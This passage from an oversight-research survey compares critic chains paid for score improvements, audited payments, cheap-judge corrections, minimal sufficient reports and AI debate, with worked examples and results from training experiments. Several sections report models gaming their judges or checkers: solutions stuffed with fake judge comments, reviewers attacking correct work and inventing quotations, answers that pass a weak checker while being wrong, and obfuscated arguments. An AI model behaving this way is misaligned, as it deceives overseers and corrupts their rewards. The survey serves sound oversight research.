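True claims are safe from misleading objections when critics can refute them cheaply. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the overseer never loses more than some measure of what it would cost to defend the right information. They haven't yet proved this, and such a limit would still allow a large loss when the defence costs $100,000.

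### What the proofs say about truth

A proper scoring rule rewards Hubinger's predictor for honest forecasts, as it would any forecaster, but the predictor is forecasting the overseer's conclusion. Suppose the engineer will settle on a 90 percent chance of a faultless month, while the predictor has evidence that the real chance is 60 percent and correctly predicts that she will never accept it. If she scores the predictor against her own final view, using the logarithmic rule with *b* at $100, reporting 60 percent instead of 90 costs it $22.63. The same rule would favour reporting 60 percent if she scored forecasts against the event instead.

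The marginal-value theorem is also about what the overseer comes to believe. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want her to receive the information that is best for her given everything the critics know, so that she can decide as if she were as well informed as they are. They call this her extrapolated volition. The theorem establishes only the weaker claim that no other critic can profitably answer the information she receives, and the audit example shows that this information may not be the best for her.

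Even the weaker result assumes an ideal overseer. In the model, she and the critics start from the same probabilities, and she draws the right conclusion from everything she hears. A critic can't simply deceive her with a false statement, because she treats the critic's choice to make that statement as evidence and knows how much that evidence is worth. The model therefore rules out the kind of false argument Hubinger worries about, one that still convinces the overseer after she has heard every reply, but a real overseer might well meet one.

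Grace makes the more modest assumption that the buyer can verify each piece of evidence. An engineer who can open the trial records and confirm that the code paid a customer twice doesn't have to trust a critic about it. She may still not know which facts the critic left out, or how much weight to give the ones she has. If she can't trust her own judgement even that far, she could remove it from the settlement altogether. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) does this by settling a market at random, with odds equal to the market's final price.

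## Does the overseer's workload stay bounded too?

No, the cap covers only payments to critics, and the overseer also has to spend time scoring the answers. She may pay three hundred critics no more in total than she would pay three, but she would have about 75 times as many answers to score. Her workload also depends on how long she spends on each answer.

### Scoring every version

A chain of *T* revisions contains *T* + 1 answers, including the starting one. Almost all the payment terms cancel, as *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) notes, so the overseer could calculate the total payment from the first and last scores alone. But she needs every score in between to divide the money among the critics.

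This hardly matters for forecasts. Once the engineer knows whether the refund code ran for a month without a fault, a computer can score three hundred forecasts instantly. Running hidden tests on three hundred programs takes only computing time. The burden is heaviest when a person has to judge each version. Suppose an expert needs four hours to check a summary of two hundred papers against the papers themselves. Scoring the original summary and three revisions then takes 16 hours. With three hundred revisions, it takes 1,204 hours, or about thirty weeks of full-time work.

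### Scoring a random sample of chains

The overseer can save most of that time by scoring only some chains. She announces that once a chain has ended, she will audit it with probability *q* and otherwise pay nothing. To make up for the unpaid chains, she divides each payment by *q*:

**payment if audited = (new score − old score) ÷ *q***

A critic's expected payment is *q* times this amount, so it still equals the original difference. The revision that had the highest expected payment before still does, and the expected number of scores falls to *q* × (*T* + 1).

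The next table applies this to a chain of 300 revisions. The summary starts at 60 points out of 100, and each point is worth a dollar.

| Chance of audit | Expected hours of scoring | Payment for gaining 15 points | Debt for losing 10 points | Largest possible bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,204 | $15 | $10 | $40 |
| 50% | 602 | $30 | $20 | $80 |
| 10% | 120 | $150 | $100 | $400 |
| 1% | 12 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $4,000 |

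At a 10 percent audit rate, a critic that gained 15 points gets $150 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its average payment is still $15, but the standard deviation is $45. The chains to audit have to be drawn after the last submission, because a critic that knew its chain wouldn't be audited could submit anything without affecting its pay.

Auditing a chain still takes the overseer 1,204 hours. The overseer could instead pick one of the three hundred revisions at random, score the versions just before and after it, and multiply that critic's payment by 300. This takes eight hours however long the chain is, and each critic's expected payment stays the same. But a 15-point gain now earns either $4,500 or nothing, and the total paid matches the chain's overall improvement only on average. If one revision could raise the score from 0 to 100, the largest possible bill would be $30,000.

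Wang and Pfeiffer apply the same correction to decision markets, in which people forecast the results of several options but the decision maker tries only one. They show that dividing by a small probability raises the maximum a forecaster can lose. For a chain of critics, a deposit that would be $60 if scoring were certain has to be $600 at a 10 percent audit rate. In the market form, the extra risk falls on the overseer, because a share that would normally pay $1 has to pay $10. Nobody knows in advance how many shares critics will buy, so no reserve is sure to cover what the overseer might owe. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk.

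Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much random audits increase the risk in payments. Six language models reported how confident they were in their own work, and a coordinator used the two highest-ranked contributions. When the researchers audited each model with a probability of 10 percent, the variance of its payments was 15.4 times the full-audit level on a web-search task and 30.1 times on a database task. They audited nobody in just over half the rounds, about what six independent draws at 10 percent would produce. They kept the models' reports fixed while varying the audit rate, so the experiment did not test whether models stay honest when audits are rare.

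Part of that increase comes from paying for a whole score, because a payment that would almost always be positive becomes zero most of the time. When critics are paid only for the improvement, a critic that changes nothing receives nothing whether or not the overseer audits it, so auditing adds no risk in that case.

She could also leave the payments at their original size and accept a weaker incentive. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant checks some of the grades. Students who are checked earn more for agreeing with the assistant, and the rest get a flat payment. A student then works carefully only if the chance of a check, multiplied by the extra pay that careful work earns when checked, exceeds the effort. By the same reasoning, a critic that spends $3 to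 find a $15 improvement needs an audit rate of at least 20 percent. Gao and colleagues also proved that, for all the suitable schemes they knew of, rewarding unchecked students for agreeing with each other requires more checks than the flat payment does, because students can agree on something superficial, such as the number of grammatical mistakes.

### Audits in training

The same formula works as a training reward. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version in which an answer earns its verified result divided by the audit rate if the trainer checks it, and nothing otherwise.

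*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how much difference a few audits can make. A language model was trained to replace digits according to given rules, but the automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. After training on the checker's verdicts alone, the model's answers to test prompts passed the check 99.4 percent of the time but were right only 2.2 percent of the time. When the researchers also audited accepted answers, correctness rose above its starting level at all three audit rates they tried, the lowest being 25 percent. The task was small and artificial, and the audits always revealed the right answer.

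An overseer can check suspicious revisions more often without changing anyone's expected payment, as long as she gives every revision some chance of an audit and divides its payment by that chance. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested targeted audits on programming tasks with weak tests, but used a fixed reward for a caught cheat instead of dividing by the audit chance. Audits started with the groups of attempts that had the fewest passes. When a caught cheat earned the same reward as a failure, targeting was no better than auditing random groups. When the reward for a caught cheat was as far below that for a failure as the reward for a pass was above it, targeting removed the cheating with half the labels.

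### Using a cheap judge between audits

An overseer can reduce the risk for critics by having an AI judge score every version and using her own audits to correct it:

**payment = judge's estimate of the improvement + (if audited) (real improvement − judge's estimate) ÷ *q***

Suppose a revision gains 15 points, the judge estimates 12, and the audit rate is 10 percent. The critic gets $12 without an audit and $42 with one. The payment still averages $15, but its standard deviation falls from $45 to $9.

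Fooling the judge doesn't pay on average either. If a revision makes the answer 10 points worse but the judge thinks it is 40 points better, the critic collects $40 nine times out of ten and owes $460 otherwise, for an average loss of $10. The scheme works only if the overseer can collect the $460.

The saving depends on how closely the judge agrees with the overseer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used the same kind of correction to measure the quality of a search engine. Adding a language model's verdicts on 60,000 searches to 30 human labels cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Using only 3,000 verdicts worked almost as well, so adding more machine verdicts soon helps very little. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the rate of human sampling can fall to zero only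 if the judge is perfect, so the overseer can't phase out her own checks altogether.

### When another attempt no longer pays

The cap on payments also limits how much work the chain can support. Suppose the critics can earn at most *R* dollars in total, and each serious attempt costs a critic *c* dollars in computing time. If they make *n* attempts, they spend *n* × *c*, so as a group they can break even only if:

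***n* ≤ *R* ÷ *c***

For refund code that starts out passing 60 of 100 tests, *R* is $40. If an attempt costs $2, the critics can recover the cost of at most 20 attempts. Three hundred attempts would cost them $600.

The chain will usually stop well before that limit, because early revisions gain the most. Suppose each attempt fixes, on average, a quarter of the remaining failures. The first attempt gains 10 tests, the second 7.5 and the sixth 2.4. A seventh would gain only 1.8 tests, less than its cost, so no critic makes it. The table compares this with two ways of keeping the chain going.

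| What the overseer pays | Attempts worth making | Tests still failing | Overseer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per test | 6 | 7.1 | $32.88 |
| $2 per test | 9 | 3.0 | $73.99 |
| $1 per test and $1.50 per attempt | 11 | 1.7 | $54.81 |

Doubling the payment per test adds only three attempts because the gains keep shrinking. Covering most of the cost of each attempt achieves more for less money, but a critic could collect $1.50 for returning the code unchanged. The engineer would be safer supplying the computing time herself and limiting the number of attempts she subsidises.

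Stopping early is sometimes right. If the engineer values each extra passing test at a dollar, she shouldn't want a critic to spend $2 to gain 1.8 tests. It becomes a problem when a fault matters more to her than the payment reflects. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the code still contains a fault that would cost her company $10,000, and that fixing it would make 15 more tests pass. Looking for it would be worth up to $500 to her, but a critic would expect to earn only 75 cents.

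This makes it hard to know when a chain has finished. A critic that searches carefully and finds nothing earns the same as one that never looked, but it has spent $2 on the search. If the rule is to stop after, say, five critics in a row leave the answer unchanged, the chain may stop because the code is sound or because no critic expected a search to pay.

Raising the rate towards the end would make the damage-and-repair trick profitable again. If the engineer paid $1 per test in the first ten rounds and $2 after that, a critic could break 30 tests in round ten, owe $30, and earn $60 for fixing them in round eleven.

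### How much the overseer has to read

Auditing reduces the number of answers the overseer scores, but each one may still be long. Critics that improve an answer by adding to it can make her work harder, because even useful details take time to read. Hudson and colleagues want critics to provide only the details that matter to her decision.

In their example, an overseer has to choose between keeping old software and installing an update. There are four possible outcomes, worth 10, 9, 5 and 0 to her. A critic knows these probabilities:

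| Outcome | Value | Old software | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The critic can shorten its report by grouping outcomes and giving only each group's combined probability. The overseer then treats the outcomes in a group as equally likely. If the two options look equally good, she keeps the old software.

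| What the report distinguishes | Old software | Update | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.00 | 6.00 | Old |
| Success from failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | Update |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| All four outcomes | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |

Here she makes the wrong choice with a little information and the right one with a little more, so "the shortest sufficient report" can mean two things. It can mean the shortest report after which no further detail would change her choice, and for that she needs three groups. It can also mean the shortest report with which she makes the same choice as she would with full information. An empty report is then enough, because she would keep the old software anyway.

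### Why one critic isn't enough

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can reliably get either kind of report from a single critic, unless the overseer can write her entire decision procedure into the formula. For some decisions, no information would change her mind, so the shortest sufficient report is empty and the formula has to give an empty report the highest score. But the critic can then submit an empty report even when information would change her mind. She can't tell the two cases apart, because the report looks the same and she later sees only how her chosen option turned out.

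A longer report can have the same problem. Suppose the update's entire 75 percent chance of success were a chance of exceeding the target. It would then be worth 7.75, and she should install it. But the three-group report would not change, so she would still keep the old software.

The solution is to pay another critic to look for whatever the report left out. In the *second-opinion mechanism*, critic 1 submits a report and critic 2 may add detail to it. Each report has a simplicity score between 0 and 1, which falls as the report gets longer. The overseer considers what she would decide after each report, and critic 1 receives:

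**2 × simplicity of report 1 − simplicity of report 2 − 4 if the decision changes**

Critic 2 receives the same amount with the sign reversed, so the overseer pays nothing on balance and the two can't gain by colluding. Suppose the reports are sets of at most 24 tests for comparing two programs, and simplicity is 1 minus the number of tests divided by 24. These are some possible results:

| Tests from critic 1 | Tests added by critic 2 | Does the decision change? | Critic 1's reward |
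|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No | 0.917 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 0.958 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | −3.000 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | −2.958 |

Critic 1 gains about 0.04 by leaving out a test if nobody can exploit the omission, but loses about 4 if critic 2 can. Its best strategy is therefore to submit the shortest report that no further detail would overturn. Critic 2 then has nothing useful to add and repeats the report.

The *rebuttal mechanism* is for an overseer who only wants to reach the right decision. Critic 1 gets another turn and may add detail to critic 2's version. Critic 1 loses 8 points if the final decision differs from the one its original report led to. If critic 2 changes the decision and critic 1 changes it back, critic 2 receives a penalty. In the software example, critic 1 can safely submit an empty report. If critic 2 then switches the decision in favor of the update by separating success from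 failure, critic 1 can switch it back by separating minor from major failures.

These results assume that both critics know everything relevant and that adding detail has no downside for them except a lower simplicity score. The audit that nobody could afford to defend in the marginal-value mechanism has no counterpart here. The basic mechanisms also take the critics' probabilities as given. Hudson and colleagues describe an extended version in which both critics also make predictions, and each earns its own prediction's score minus the other's.

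### Which rewards cancel in a longer chain

A trainer may prefer to use one model in every position. In the *memoryless* version, each copy sees only the previous report and replaces it with any report it likes. Critic *i*'s reward is:

**simplicity of report *i* − simplicity of report (*i* − 1) + bonus for overturning report (*i* − 1) − charge if report (*i* + 1) overturns report *i***

A critic can overturn a report only by adding detail that changes the overseer's decision. The critic who does this earns a bonus of 2 plus the simplicity of both reports, and the critic whose report was overturned loses the same amount.

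Suppose the starting report contains 6 tests and leads the overseer to prefer program A. Critic 1 cuts the report to one test. Critic 2 adds a second test, which makes her prefer program B. Critic 3 repeats critic 2's report, which ends the chain.

| Critic | Tests in report | Preferred program | Change in simplicity | Bonus or charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.208 | −3.875 | −3.667 |
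| 2 | 2 | B | −0.042 | 3.875 | 3.833 |
| 3 | 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole chain | | | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

When a chain's rewards are added up, the simplicity terms telescope and critic 2's bonus cancels critic 1's charge. A bonus for overturning the starting report is not cancelled, because no critic wrote that report and so none is charged for it. Once a chain has settled, its total reward is therefore the last report's simplicity minus the first one's, plus this bonus if critic 1 earned it. The total can never exceed 4, even with three hundred critics.

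The size of the bonus also determines which kind of report the chain settles on. With the bonus above, a critic that changes the decision still has a net gain if the next critic changes it back, so it always benefits from exposing a report that more detail could overturn. The trainer can get the effect of a rebuttal instead by replacing the bonus with a flat 2 points and giving another 2 for restoring an earlier decision. A critic then loses by making a change that the next one can reverse.

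Neither version accounts for how much a changed decision matters. In the software example, the options differ by only 0.15 with full information, yet switching between them earns the whole bonus. Hudson and colleagues suggest paying the bonus only when the improvement in the decision outweighs the extra reading, but the overseer would then have to say how large the improvement is.

### Revealing as few pixels as possible

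Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. One model chose which pixels to reveal, and a judge model had to recognise the digit from those alone. The set of revealed pixels, called a mask, stood in for the report.

After 400 training steps with the memoryless second-opinion reward, masks averaged 34.9 pixels, or 54.3 when one mask had to serve for two images. The judge recognised 98.6 percent of the digits in both cases. In one training run, the model first revealed more pixels, then began to cut them, for a while too many. The reward for changing the judge's decision corrected this, and the masks shrank again with less loss of information.

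The masks were short and usually led to the right digit, but many were less secure than the theorem guarantees. The researchers tried to change the judge's decision by revealing up to 32 more pixels. They also checked whether the judge would decide the same way after seeing the whole image. Only 41 percent of the masks for single images and 18 percent of those for pairs passed both tests.

The researchers made training stricter by penalizing a critic for the most damaging of eight possible replies, instead of the average of four, and by counting much smaller shifts in the judge's opinion as changes of decision. This raised the share of secure single-image masks to 91 percent, but the average mask grew from 31 to 72 pixels. For pairs, the strictest setting that still produced short masks made 84 percent of them secure, but they took 126 pixels instead of 47. An overseer who wants reports that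 nobody can overturn may therefore have to read more than twice as much.

### Choosing tests for a judge

The other experiments used short Python problems. A model read two attempted solutions and wrote tests to help a judge decide which was better. Hudson and colleagues first tried twelve prompts on Claude Opus 5, with Claude Sonnet 5 judging from the test results without seeing the code.

A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under 2, but the tests were less useful to the judge. Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal mechanism did better than the ordinary prompts on both counts. The judge was right 86 percent of the time, with an average of 2.5 tests, when the prompt explained the rebuttal scores. The researchers ran only the first turn of the game and gave no rewards, so the result shows that describing the mechanism makes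 a good prompt, but not how well the incentives work.

They then trained eight openly available models with the memoryless second-opinion reward, allowing at most 8 tests per report. Each model was judged by a copy of itself that was also given the code. The table shows results on problems held back from training. Accuracy covers only pairs in which one solution was clearly better.

| Model | Tests before | Tests after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
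|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

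Six models ended up writing fewer tests, though the drop for Nemotron 3 Ultra wasn't statistically significant. Nemotron 3 Super wrote slightly more, and Granite 4.2 3B wrote one test more while its judge became less accurate. The researchers think that the smallest model couldn't learn the mechanism, while the largest already wrote suitable reports without training.

Accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, and the three that cut the most tests lost between 4 and 9 points. The paper describes accuracy as nearly flat because only Nemotron 3 Nano's decline was statistically significant. Some of the figures from before training are also unreliable. About 95 percent of Nemotron 3 Nano's responses were in the wrong format at that stage, and the table counts only the rest.

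### The cost of training

Once a model has learned to write such reports, the overseer can ask it for one and read nothing else. Training the model takes far more of her attention, because the rewards depend on what she would decide after each report. In the digit experiment, the trainer estimated each critic's charge by sampling four possible replies to its report. A game of eight turns could therefore require 41 decisions: one on the starting mask, eight on the masks that followed, and 32 on the sampled replies. The judge was a model, so these decisions took no human attention.

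Hudson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a human overseer's decisions and asking her only about final decisions and cases where the prediction is uncertain. But if the model is confident and wrong about an intermediate report, nobody will ask her, and critics could earn rewards for exploiting the mistake. She would also have to check some confident predictions at random.

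## How does it compare with debate?

Debate rewards an AI system for beating an opponent in front of a judge, whereas a chain rewards each critic for the change in the answer's score. Debate needs no tests or answer key, and it can settle a long calculation while the judge checks only a few steps. But it can reward a false objection that the judge believes, and one side may win even when both are wrong.

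### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two systems see the question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater wins, the other loses. After training, the overseer can ask for an answer without running a debate.

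In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to something the judge can check, instead of listing every advantage of both places.

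All this depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. In their small experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### Who gains from exposing an error

Suppose a model finds that the refund code sometimes pays twice. In a debate, it can win by showing the engineer this one fault, even if it can't fix it, and it then gains nothing by pointing out a second. In a chain scored by hidden tests, it earns nothing for only pointing out a fault but can earn money for each one it repairs. Debate therefore makes better use of a model that can find faults but not fix them.

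The next table compares the rewards for a model that reviews someone else's answer. In the debate, the model gets 1 if the judge rejects the answer and 0 otherwise. In the chain, the overseer has an answer key and scores a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0.

| Original answer | What the reviewing model does | Debate, careful judge | Debate, gullible judge | Chain with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
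| Right | Accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Argues for a wrong answer instead | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Points out the fault only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Supplies the right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a gullible judge, debate rewards attacking a right answer as much as correcting a wrong one. The answer key prevents this in the chain. If the engineer scored the chain by her own opinion instead, a critic could earn a reward of 1 by misleading her with the same false objection.

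The two methods also differ when nobody has a good answer. Suppose the current refund code passes 60 tests, and two models propose new versions that pass 45 and 50. In a debate between them, a careful judge would pick the version that passes 50, even though the engineer would be better off keeping her old code. In a chain, a critic that replaced the old code with that version would owe $10.

A chain can also include any number of critics without raising the cap on total payment. Irving and colleagues discuss debates with more than two participants, but their basic game has two. Hubinger suspects that market making, in which critics try to move a prediction of the overseer's final opinion, gives better answers than debate because it isn't limited to two sides, though he says he doesn't believe this very strongly.

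### A judge who can add only two numbers

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah argued that debate can answer much harder questions than market making for the same amount of reading. He imagined a judge who wants the sum of a long list but can add only two numbers at a time.

Suppose the list is 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6, 4, which adds up to 38, and debater A claims the total is 40. A has to state a sum for each half of the list, and debater B picks the half whose sum is wrong.

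| Numbers in dispute | A's claim | A's sums for the two halves | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6, 4 | 40 | 17 and 23 | B disputes the 23 |
| 9, 2, 6, 4 | 23 | 11 and 12 | B disputes the 12 |
| 6, 4 | 12 | none | The judge adds them and gets 10 |

The judge needs three additions to see that A is wrong. Doubling the list adds one more, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes ten. The transcript grows with the logarithm of *N*, the length of the list. In market making, the overseer has to reach the right total herself from arguments she can check. That takes 1,023 additions for the same list, so her reading grows in proportion to *N*.

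Shah was applying a theorem by Irving and colleagues about a judge limited to polynomial-time work, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With such a judge and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge instead checks a single answer without an opponent, it can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. According to Shah, market making is also limited to NP.

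The example shows that a judge can rely on steps she never checks if an opponent would have challenged the wrong ones. Both debaters must therefore know the sums of all the parts. If B couldn't tell which half was wrong, A might win.

### When arguments cite the model's own answers

Hubinger replied that market making can match this if the critic is allowed to cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. To sum a list of numbers, for example, the overseer accepts an argument that either states the sum of a list with only one number or adds the predictor's answers for the two halves of a longer list.

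Hubinger's proof starts with the shortest lists and works up to longer ones. If the predictor gives a wrong sum for a single number, the critic can expose the error at once, so a stable predictor, one whose answers no argument can change, must get these right. Once the predictor is right about all shorter lists, the critic can expose any wrong sum for the next longer list by adding the correct sums of two shorter ones. A stable predictor therefore gives the right total immediately, and the overseer has almost nothing to read. Hubinger thought the argument extended to every problem a computer can solve in principle, which would put market making ahead of debate.

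Shah objected that the overseer would now be trusting answers she can't check. An argument for "8 − 5 = 2" might rely on the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, while the argument for "2 + 5 = 8" relies on its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Both are wrong, but each follows from the other. The overseer could spot the errors here, but perhaps not in much longer equations. Such circles can't arise with lists of numbers, because every argument relies on answers about shorter lists. But for a question like whether a design is safe, it's often unclear which questions count as smaller.

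Debate has some protection against circular arguments, because the judge sees the whole line of argument and the opponent can point out the circle, but only if the circle fits in the transcript. Another participant in the discussion suggested deducting from a debater's score each time they ask to examine a claim more deeply, so that a debater who kept arguing in a circle would lose.

Hubinger's proof shows that correct answers to all the smaller questions would support a correct answer to the large one, but not that training would produce correct answers. A participant noted that mistakes become more likely as the number of smaller answers grows. Adding up a list of 1,024 numbers involves 1,022 smaller sums, not counting the single numbers. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be only 36 percent. Shah's example shows that wrong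 answers can support one another, but not that they often would. He thought the problem might be unimportant, since a true claim can usually be supported in many ways. Both he and Hubinger wanted to see experiments.

Little of this matters for a chain scored by ground truth. If the engineer will learn the real total, she can score every answer without reading any arguments, and a critic gains nothing by citing a wrong answer. But someone or something has to do the 1,023 additions, so debate's advantage is greatest where the truth takes the most work to establish. If the engineer scores the chain by her own opinion, the problems of length and circular support return.

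### Flaws that nobody can find

Splitting a claim into parts can also help a dishonest debater. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors in any reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but doesn't know which one to dispute.

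Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments. One way around it is to make debaters write out the complete argument for the judge, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes. But then debate no longer saves work by examining only one branch.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim, and the other, the estimator, states the probability that it is true. Each round then goes as follows:

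1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim.
3. The prover earns the difference between the two probabilities if it named the right direction and loses it otherwise. The estimator gets the opposite amount.
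4. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 70 percent chance, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90 percent. A prover that had said 70 percent was too low earns an average of 0.20 times that round's stake. This is the same as the profit on a share bought at 70 cents and worth 90. But the payments don't telescope as they do in Hanson's rule, because the stakes grow from round to round.

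Suppose a false claim has ten parts, and both models can detect that one part is false but can't identify which. The estimator can assign the whole claim a 0 percent probability of being true and each part 90 percent. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is only 10 points too low. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw.

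Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without much more computing power if each claim has only a few parts. Each additional part multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by about eight. An honest prover can win on average if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this still holds even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is less stable than this.

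The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. If small changes can grow up to fourfold at each step and there are five levels of splitting, the guarantee is 1/4,096, when the final round is worth up to 1. The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability. Three additional authors found the error and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

A chain of forecasts avoids the problem of hidden flaws if the true answer is eventually revealed. A critic that has run the quick test can lower the forecast probability that the number is prime from 99 to 1 percent without naming a factor. With the logarithmic rule and *b* at $100, it earns about $460 once the number is shown not to be prime. In a chain of written answers, however, a critic that knows the refund code contains a fault but can't find it has nothing to submit unless it rewrites the code. Still, if the hidden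 tests catch the fault, the critic that introduced it loses money.

When the score is the overseer's opinion, a chain has much the same weakness as debate. In the marginal-value mechanism, a true claim could fail because defending it would cost $100,000, just as an obfuscated argument can succeed in debate because refuting it would cost too much.

### What happened when researchers trained models with debate

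*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged. Most experiments have skipped this training and only prompted models to argue. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

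Training on a judge's verdict without an opponent can teach a model to convince the judge without becoming more accurate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models to solve school mathematics problems for a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. The researchers had suppressed the models' reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left more room for the judge to accept wrong answers.

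In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In the debate version, the model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role as reviewer, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The writer's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and the reviewer's reward was the share that it was wrong. In the comparison version, the judge saw only the solution.

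On new problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. Training on the real answers reached 77.3 percent. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but without a reviewer it later fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to exploit the judge. For example, by the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or the reviewer. An overseer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is valuable.

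But the reviewer also learned to attack correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the reviewer from explaining subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the reviewer invented quotations from the solution. Letting the author reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy also rose while the reviewer misled the judge with spurious objections.

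Rewarding the reviewer for improvement would remove its incentive to attack correct solutions, but only if the overseer had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar by rewarding a reviewer for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The reviewer learned slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself. The difficulty was in convincing the judge, which a critic doesn't have to do if its own answer is checked against an answer key.

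Good results in training would not be enough to show that a research agent trained through debate is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out four claims that a safety argument would need to support: the agent is good at debate, skill at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest once deployed, and its work can tolerate some errors.

### When a reviewer helps a weak judge

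Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied prompted models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw an answer and its author's defence of it, either alone or with comments from a reviewer, which could agree or disagree with the author. The table shows how much the reviewer improved the judge's verdicts, using a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the claims itself when its verdict was correct.

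| Author and reviewer | Judge | Gain, in points | Checked, no reviewer | Checked, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
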